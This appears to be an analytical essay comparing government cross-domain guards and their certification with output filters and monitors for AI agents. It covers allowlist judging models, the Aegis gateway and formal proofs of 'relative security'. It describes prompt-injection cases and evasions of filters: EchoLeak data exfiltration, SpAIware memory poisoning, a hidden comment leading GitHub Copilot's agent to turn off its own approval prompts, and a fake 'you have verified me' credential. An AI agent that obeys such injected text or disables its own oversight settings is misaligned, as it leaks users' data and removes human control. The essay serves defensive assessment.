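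3. The company writes a blocklist of known attacks. It can also include harmless requests that lie outside the agent's job.
4. The company resolves any overlap between the lists, so that only one rule applies to each kind of message.

Separate lists cover requests and responses. The company tests each revision on examples that didn't prompt the change, and a person must approve the revision before it takes effect.

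Pal and colleagues considered four ways of comparing a message with the lists.

| Design | How it decides | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | Compares the message with stored examples | Fastest, but weak on new kinds of message, and every agent needs its own examples |
| Specially trained classifier | Applies what it learned from examples for particular agents | Works less well for new agents or changed lists |
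| Similarity search plus a language model | Sends only uncertain cases to the model | Accurate, but the company has to maintain both parts |
| Language model alone | Reads the lists and the message | Rated as accurate as the combination, and simpler to run |

Of the four designs, they chose the language model alone. They compared the designs only with ratings such as "high" and "low", so a reader can't tell how close the choice was.

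Uber deployed Qwen3-30B-A3B, which approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests but also 15% of attacks, with a median delay of 95 milliseconds. A related model approved only 7% of attacks and 96% to 99% of legitimate requests, but took 150 milliseconds. Uber wanted nine calls in ten to finish within 100 milliseconds. Designers of a cross-domain guard would probably have accepted the longer delay to block more attacks.

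### Accuracy, false alarms and delay

To test the lists, the researchers built a benchmark covering agents for office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. The main comparison used 2,000 messages, about half of which the filter should block. Some of those were attacks, and others were reasonable requests or responses outside the agent's job, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking agent. The table gives percentages.

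| What the judging model received | Accuracy | Bad messages approved | Legitimate messages blocked | Out-of-job messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 85.7 | 25.0 | 3.7 | 57.3 |
| An allowlist | 93.2 | 9.9 | 3.7 | 83.3 |
| An allowlist revised after studying the errors | 95.9 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 93.5 |
| A blocklist | 71.2 | 49.0 | 8.7 | 14.5 |
| An allowlist and a blocklist | 94.9 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 96.8 |

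The blocklist caught 87.2% of the attacks but very few of the harmless requests outside the agent's purpose, since nobody can list everything an agent isn't for. This is good evidence that listing what is permitted, as the guard builders prefer, still helps when the list is in prose. Revising the allowlist also improved results on messages that hadn't informed the revision, so the gain isn't just overfitting.

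Pal and colleagues prefer the revised allowlist alone because it has the highest accuracy, but accuracy weights a leak and a needless refusal equally. Adding the blocklist reduced the number of bad messages approved from 47 to 20 and increased the number of legitimate messages blocked from 36 to 82. A company that worries more about leaks than about blocking legitimate messages might well choose both lists.

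False alarms would also make up a larger share of blocks in ordinary traffic, where few messages are bad. If 100 of 10,000 messages should be blocked, the revised allowlist would stop about 95 of them along with about 356 legitimate ones, so nearly four blocks in five would be mistakes. Uber reports lower error rates from its own service, with fewer than 1% of legitimate messages blocked and fewer than 2% of bad ones allowed, but nobody outside the company has confirmed those figures.

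The delay is small because the model produces only one token (allow or block) and the server can reuse earlier work on the about 93% of the input that stays the same from call to call. In a later test of the deployed system on one processor, the median delay was between 19 and 25 milliseconds, and nine calls in ten finished within about 61 milliseconds, excluding the network.

### Whether this is default-deny release

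The allowlist-only version denies by default, but it handles unforeseen messages differently from a guard. A guard's code removes an undeclared field every time, while Persona Guardrail relies on a model's judgment of whether an unfamiliar message resembles something on the list. In the test, the model wrongly approved 4.7% of the messages it should have stopped. I would therefore call this version an approximation of default-deny release, since its default is an instruction that the model usually follows.

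The approximation is most convincing for narrow jobs. The filter caught 98.4% of out-of-job messages for the banking agent and 97.6% for the travel agent, but only 85.6% for the workplace-chat agent. Pal and colleagues attribute the lower figure to fluent requests borrowed from other agents' jobs. It would also fit with a chat agent's job being less clearly defined. For a banking assistant, a written purpose can largely substitute for a security domain, and the company can write one without labelling any data.

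The purchasing agent's purpose is too broad to protect the price ceiling. "Negotiate prices with approved suppliers" permits the letter that mentions the mid-forties, because the letter is such a negotiation. In terms of contextual integrity, the list describes the sender's job but does little to specify which facts suit which recipient. Someone could add "never disclose the company's highest price", but the model would then have to recognise a disclosure in any form.

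The benchmark takes its labels from the same allowlists that the filter enforces, so it can't test whether those lists are right. The filter also doesn't check the agent's tool calls, so it would miss a letter that the purchasing agent sent with a mail tool. The tests cover customers who attack the agent directly, but not instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

Li and colleagues warned in their audit of coding agents that a judging model can be deceived. Pal and colleagues had several strong models try repeatedly to get past the filter. Even when the most capable attacker had the exact text of the allowlist, the filter blocked more than 85% of its attacks. That is respectable, but the attacking models refused between 17% and 71% of first attempts, so a willing attacker might do better. A guard's schema is equally strict whether or not the attacker has read it.

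### The judgement behind a real classification

A defender of judging models can reply that guards also depend on human judgement. An official had to decide that the ship-tracking data was secret, and somebody had to decide that a tenth of a degree was coarse enough for the ally. Other officials might have decided differently. The guard applies the decisions it is given exactly, even if they are wrong.

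Pieces of classified information can also be more sensitive together than separately. The guard removes the sensor's name from every position report, but an ally that plotted a year of reports on a map might be able to estimate the sensor's range. A guard that checked the reports one at a time would release them all, because each complies with the policy. Officials can give a collection a higher classification than its parts, but only if someone notices what the collection reveals.

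The reply is correct but incomplete, and it means agents haven't introduced a wholly new problem. The main difference is when the judgement happens and who makes it. An official with authority over the information decides once, in advance, and writes down the result. A wrong rule fails in the same way every time, so people have a good chance of finding and correcting it. A judging model decides afresh for each message and may treat two similar letters differently. Agents themselves also vary between runs. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks with a leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points.

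The company can return some of the judgement to a person. When the head of purchasing sets the ceiling, she could add that only purchasing and finance may know it, and that the agent may use it to choose offers but may not state it or hint at it to a supplier. A judging model could then compare each letter with a stated norm, which models do relatively well, and would probably stop the one about the mid-forties. But she would have to write such a note for every sensitive fact, and any fact she forgot would be unprotected.

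*Judging Before Propagation* (2026) gives a judging model the five parameters of a flow and tells it to assess what the text means, regardless of its label. The model also has to consider what the text would reveal when combined with information already disclosed, so it must take earlier messages into account.

In the valve negotiation, the judge would have to read the agent's offers as a series. Offers of $38, $41, $43 and $44 suggest a limit of about $45 because the increases are shrinking, but no single letter reveals that limit. A judge that detected the pattern would still have to choose between allowing the last offer and stopping a negotiation the company wants to continue.

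## Separate certification: the US assessment of guards and tests of agent filters

A company that installs an output filter has to decide how much to trust it. The filter's developer has usually tested it, but developers mostly test against attacks they have thought of, and they want a good result. For guards, the US government leaves that judgement to a separate body.

### Approving a US guard

An office in the National Security Agency (NSA) writes the security requirements for guards, oversees the testing programme and researches threats to the devices, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The office formally began work in February 2019, when it replaced an earlier management office, according to Adam.

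The requirements are called Raise the Bar. They cover a guard's design, development, assessment and deployment, and the office revises them every year to address new threats and newly discovered flaws. They apply to every guard the US government operates and to those developed for its foreign military sales. The office distributes the full text only through restricted government sites, so outsiders can't see exactly what a guard must do to pass.

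An agency that wants to connect two networks goes through roughly these steps:

1. It confirms that it needs a guard, and its own cross-domain support office helps it choose one.
2. It looks for a suitable device on the baseline, the NSA office's list of approved devices. A guard has to be on this list before the agency can deploy it.
3. If the device is new or modified, a laboratory certified by the office tests it, and officials estimate the risk of using it.
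4. Engineers install the guard and testers examine it in place. Officials then assess the risk again for the actual installation.
5. Once the guard is running, inspectors visit, the vendor supplies patches, and the agency has to renew the approval every year.

Before a laboratory test, the testers read the device's documentation, visit its developer and write a test plan. A full assessment covers every feature, including those the customer doesn't intend to use, which is sensible because an attacker may exploit them. A narrower "delta" assessment covers everything that has changed since the last test. A "regression" assessment covers the repairs a developer makes after testers find faults.

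The programme also tests rule sets and installations separately. The navy's guard for position reports shows why each needs its own test.

| What testers assess | A fault they might find |
|---|---|
| The device | A malformed report makes the guard skip a rule |
| The rule set | A rule leaves the sensor's name in the report |
| The installation | A second cable carries data around the guard |

Testing the parts separately also saves work. If the navy makes an agreement with another ally, it may be able to keep the same device and write new rules. Adam recommends this approach because it usually has the lowest technical and approval risk and takes the least time. Modifying an existing guard is generally cheaper and faster than building a new one. Developing and assessing a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, which is why officials discourage new designs.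 They are also pushing agencies to replace local guards with shared services run by designated providers, which cost less to secure and maintain.

### Forty-eight attacks on Aegis

The evidence for agent filters is usually a set of test results from the filter's own developers. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a filter that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. A small library inside the agent's software pauses each call and sends it to a separate gateway, which does three things:

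1. It extracts every piece of text from the call, including text buried up to 32 levels deep. If there is too much to extract, it treats the call as suspicious.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns covering seven kinds of danger. These include hostile additions to database commands, requests for password files, and phrases common in prompt injections.
3. It checks the call against the operator's policies, which are written as schemas.

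The gateway allows calls it rates low or medium risk, blocks those that violate a policy, and holds high-risk calls for a person to review. It also signs a record of each decision and links it to the previous record, so an auditor can detect later changes to the records.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the developers' test. It also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, and typically added about 8 milliseconds to a call. These are good results for a filter that a company can add to its agent with two lines of code. But 48 attacks are too few to show that the filter rarely fails.

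Suppose someone had drawn the 48 attacks at random from all those the filter would ever face. If the filter misses a fraction *p* of all attacks, the probability that it misses none of the 48 is

(1 − *p*)⁴⁸

This probability falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 0.0605. A filter that misses about 6% of attacks therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect score, so a perfect score can't rule out a miss rate that high at 95% confidence. The same calculation works for other numbers of attacks.

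| Attacks, with none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 (data theft, in the Aegis test) | 78% |
| 11 (prompt injection, in the Aegis test) | 24% |
| 48 (the whole Aegis test) | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The data theft row matters most to someone who wants to prevent leaks. Only two of the 48 attacks tried to send data out, so stopping both is very weak evidence of protection against leaks.

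The false-alarm rate is uncertain too, with a 95% range of roughly 0.4% to 2.6%. All six false alarms were legitimate database queries containing the word OR, which one of the patterns flags as a sign of an attack. The rate would be much higher for an agent that often writes such queries and might be zero for one that never uses a database.

### Attackers who choose their attacks

Even the 6% figure is too favourable to the filter. Yuan and colleagues took the attacks from published techniques rather than drawing them at random, and the filter's patterns also describe published techniques. The researchers acknowledge that new variants may get through.

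An attacker also needs only one success and can keep trying. If 1% of possible wordings get past a filter, someone who tries 300 different ones has about a 95% chance of finding one that works. Aegis is open source, so the attacker could read the patterns and avoid them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to each of twelve recent defences and got past all of them. Attack success rates against most of those defences had previously been reported as near zero.

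The purchasing agent's letter would probably get past Aegis to the supplier without any such effort, because a polite sentence about the mid-forties matches none of the danger patterns. The company would have to write a policy to stop it. Aegis also checks only the calls that pass through its library, so it would miss a network connection opened by the agent's script.

A laboratory can't try every possible message on a guard either. But if a guard is meant to remove every undeclared field, testers can check its code for that exact property, and one counterexample shows that the guard is faulty. A list of danger patterns has no comparable property, because a filter that matched all 22 patterns perfectly would still miss unlisted attacks. Testers could certify that Aegis applies its patterns correctly, but this is a much weaker claim than that it stops attacks.

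### Comparison with an agent that never obeys outsiders

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, but only after someone defines what the filter should prevent. The obvious definitions are too strict for a useful agent. A company can't require that outside text have no influence on its purchasing agent, because the agent has to respond to the supplier's quote. It also can't require that the agent's letters be independent of all private data, because they have to include some of it, such as the number of valves needed.

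Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both have the same monitor and follow the same plan, which a trusted planner fixes before the agent reads any outside text. The only difference is that the real agent's model may obey instructions hidden in outside text, while the reference agent's model reads such text but never obeys it.

Now consider two runs of the real agent in which an outsider sends the same text but the company has different secrets. If the outsider sees different messages in the two runs, the agent has leaked something that distinguishes the secrets. The agent is "relatively secure" if the reference agent could have leaked the same distinction. In symbols, let Act(*r*) be what the outsider sends in run *r* and Obs(*r*) what the outsider sees. For any two runs *r*₁ and *r*₂ of the real agent with

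Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂) and Obs(*r*₁) ≠ Obs(*r*₂),

there must be two runs *v*₁ and *v*₂ of the reference agent, with the same secrets as *r*₁ and *r*₂, such that

Act(*v*₁) = Act(*v*₂) and Obs(*v*₁) ≠ Obs(*v*₂).

The outsider may send different texts to the reference agent and the real agent. Suppose an assistant's job is to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an injection makes the assistant send the calendar, it passes, because an ordinary meeting request to the reference agent would have had the same result. The assistant fails if the injection also makes it send a password-reset code, because the reference agent never sends one.

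The main theorem requires a monitor to permanently withdraw every tool an injection could call, no later than when the agent first reads outside text. The agent is then relatively secure whatever its plan, as long as each injection asks for a single tool call and the model's decisions about when to obey don't depend on the secrets. If the monitor withdraws the mail tool one step after the agent reads an email, an injection in that email can call the tool before it is withdrawn.

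This protection also blocks legitimate work. The purchasing agent would lose its mail tool when it opened the supplier's letter, so it could never reply. Under the definition, this isn't a failure, because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't reply either. A monitor that denied every call would also pass, so somebody has to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

### A weakness in bargaining

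Relative security depends on which secrets an outsider can tell apart, not on how much the outsider learns at once. Suppose the purchasing agent's plan is to accept any quote up to the ceiling and refuse anything higher. For any two possible ceilings, the agent would accept some quote under one and refuse it under the other. An outsider can therefore tell all the possible ceilings apart by sending the reference agent one quote at a time. An injection that made the real agent write "our ceiling is $45" would not let the outsider tell apart any more ceilings than that, so the agent would still be relatively secure.

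Dongol describes the same problem with an outsider who guesses a secret, and offers a stricter definition to address it, "uniform" relative security, which requires that the text sent to the reference agent not depend on the secrets. If that text is a quote of $41, the reference agent accepts it whether the ceiling is $45 or $46. The letter distinguishes between those ceilings, so the agent fails.

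### Harmful actions and false credentials

Dongol's companion paper applies the comparison to actions. An agent has "relative integrity" if, for anything an attacker can make it do, some outside text could have made the reference agent do the same, given the same trusted inputs. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The agent fails if hidden text makes it pay Mallory £1,000 as well, because the reference agent makes only one payment. It also fails if hidden text makes it delete Bob's email.

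But it passes if hidden text changes the payee from Bob to Mallory, because the reference agent would also have paid Mallory if the invoice had named her. A company worried about false bank details would therefore have to add its own check to the plan, such as paying only known suppliers. The proof would then extend that check to the real agent.

An agent can pass both tests and still be unsafe. Dongol models a support desk where a language model decides whether an email contains the customer's correct credential. An attacker writes "you have verified me", the model accepts this, and the agent sends the order details. The action alone isn't suspicious because an honest customer with the right credential would have received the same reply, and the leak alone isn't new because the reference agent also reveals whether a credential is correct. But the attacker's email works for every customer,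 which no single honest email could do. "Relative robustness" catches this by requiring the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. The remedy is to have ordinary code compare the credentials.

| Case | No new leak | No new action | Leak and action together |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| A bill that asks the agent to pay an attacker as well | Passes | Fails | Fails |
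| GitHub Copilot switching off its own approval prompts | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Support desk | Passes | Passes | Fails |

### The verdict on Copilot's allowlist

Dongol proves that confidentiality fails in EchoLeak, the leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, with or without the domain allowlist. In two runs with the same malicious email but different private data, the answer requests two different image addresses. The reference agent, given that email both times, requests the same image. The allowlist makes no difference because it admits a service that forwards the request to the attacker.

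This result applies to one list and doesn't show that every allowlist is useless. Dongol also models a list with a single exact address, to which the agent can't attach any data. This stops an injection from sending the secret directly. But an attacker can still inject an instruction to fetch the permitted page only if the secret is 0. Someone who can see whether the request went out then learns whether the secret is 0, just as a supplier could learn the price ceiling from the agent's choice of catalogue page.

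Blocking image requests once Copilot has read outside text would pass all three tests, but it would also remove images from answers to legitimate emails. The proof leaves out Microsoft's injection classifier and link filter, so it explains why the design was weak but doesn't assess the product as Microsoft runs it.

### What a computer has checked

Dongol wrote the definitions and proofs for Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The paper on relative security has about 31,600 lines of them, including verdicts on 25 small example agents. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, helped to generate the theorems and proofs. Isabelle applies the same checks whoever wrote a proof, so Claude Code's involvement is not a reason to distrust these, but people still have to decide whether the definitions describe anything worth proving.

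They also have to establish that a real installation matches the mathematical model. Dongol lists seven assumptions:

- A trusted program runs the plan, so the model can't skip or change a step.
- The model can reach tools and outside text only through the monitor.
- Outside text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the agent to read it.
- The attacker can't see when the monitor refuses a request.
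- The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps. Showing the user an answer must not load an image from the attacker's server, for example.
- A new session erases everything the model has retained from outside text.
- Outsiders can't write to the sources that the agent trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers doesn't qualify.

These assumptions would make a reasonable checklist for assessing an installation, and real products have violated them. In a 2024 attack called SpAIware, an outsider's text that a user asked ChatGPT to read made it store an instruction in its long-term memory. ChatGPT then loaded that memory into new conversations, where the instruction made it send out the user's messages.

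The theorems also don't cover agents whose model chooses each call based on the result of the last one, because these agents have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. The theorems therefore don't apply to the purchasing agent in its usual form, although a version designed like CaMeL would come closer to being covered.

### Assessing the filter instead of the model

Neither the Aegis test nor Dongol's proofs are certification as guard builders use the term, because Yuan and colleagues tested their own filter and Dongol analysed simplified versions of other people's systems. Anyone can download Aegis and use it the same day, but a laboratory must assess a new guard before it can be used.

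Official tests of an AI model can measure how often it obeys injected instructions, and audits of its developer can establish whether the company follows its own safety procedures. Both could go well even if a customer had set up a GitLab job in a way that left it running without its sandbox. To find that fault, an assessor would have to examine the filter and the installation.

The US requirements for guards, which Adam says were built on existing ones, could be a model for agent filters. NIST publishes a general catalogue of security controls for government computers. A government committee adapted it for national security systems, and a further document adapts that version for cross-domain solutions. A similar document for agent filters could keep the general controls on passwords, logs and updates, and add requirements for routes out, behaviour on failure and the agent's ability to change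 its own settings.

### What a change reopens

The guard programme's separation of device, rules and installation works fairly well for agents, except where the filter uses a language model.

| Part of an agent's filter | Nearest guard test | Changes that call for a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's code, including what it does when it fails | Laboratory assessment | New code, or a new version of a library it uses |
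| Rules, labels and allowlists | Rule-set test | A new tool, a changed tool or a new kind of recipient |
| Routes out of the agent's environment | Site assessment | A new service, or a new connection from an existing one |
| A language model that judges messages | None | A new version of the judge, revised instructions, or a change in what the agent writes |

Kairos confines whatever runs inside its virtual machine, and Dongol's main theorem holds for any model that fits its assumptions, so a certificate for either design could remain valid when the agent's own model is replaced. That is a considerable advantage, because a company may change models several times during the two to five years it takes to build a guard.

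Adding a tool is more troublesome, because Dongol's theorem requires the monitor to withdraw every tool an injection could call. If the company adds a chat tool and forgets to put it on the list of tools to withdraw, the proof no longer applies, even though the monitor's code hasn't changed. A delta assessment suits this case well, because testers can examine just the new tool and the rules that concern it.

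Delta assessment doesn't work for a judging model. When a developer changes ten lines of a guard's code, testers can read those lines and work out what they affect. After a language model is retrained, nobody can list the messages it will judge differently. Revising its written instructions is a smaller change, but the effects are about as hard to predict, so the company has to repeat the whole test after either one.

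Repeating a test is easy because software can send a judge 299 attacks without anyone's help, but the attacks have to be new. If the developer has corrected the filter after seeing which attacks got through, a perfect score on the same 299 no longer supports a miss rate below 1%. An independent assessor could keep a private collection of attacks and replace it regularly, but the collection would still include only attacks the assessor had thought of.

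A certificate also loses its value if the agent can alter what the assessor examined. GitHub Copilot's coding agent needed the user's approval to run a command, but it could edit a settings file without approval, and one of the settings turned off the approval requirement. A comment hidden in a program could cause the agent to change that setting and then run a command without approval. Dongol describes later versions of the editor, which ask the user before the agent edits that file. An assessor should treat such settings as part of the filter and test whether the agent can change them.

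Routes out can change at any time, so a yearly renewal would often come too late. The host computer could instead try a forbidden connection before each run and refuse to start the agent if the connection succeeded. This check would detect a missing GitLab sandbox, but it wouldn't have detected the way out through OpenAI's package proxy, because OpenAI had blocked direct connections.
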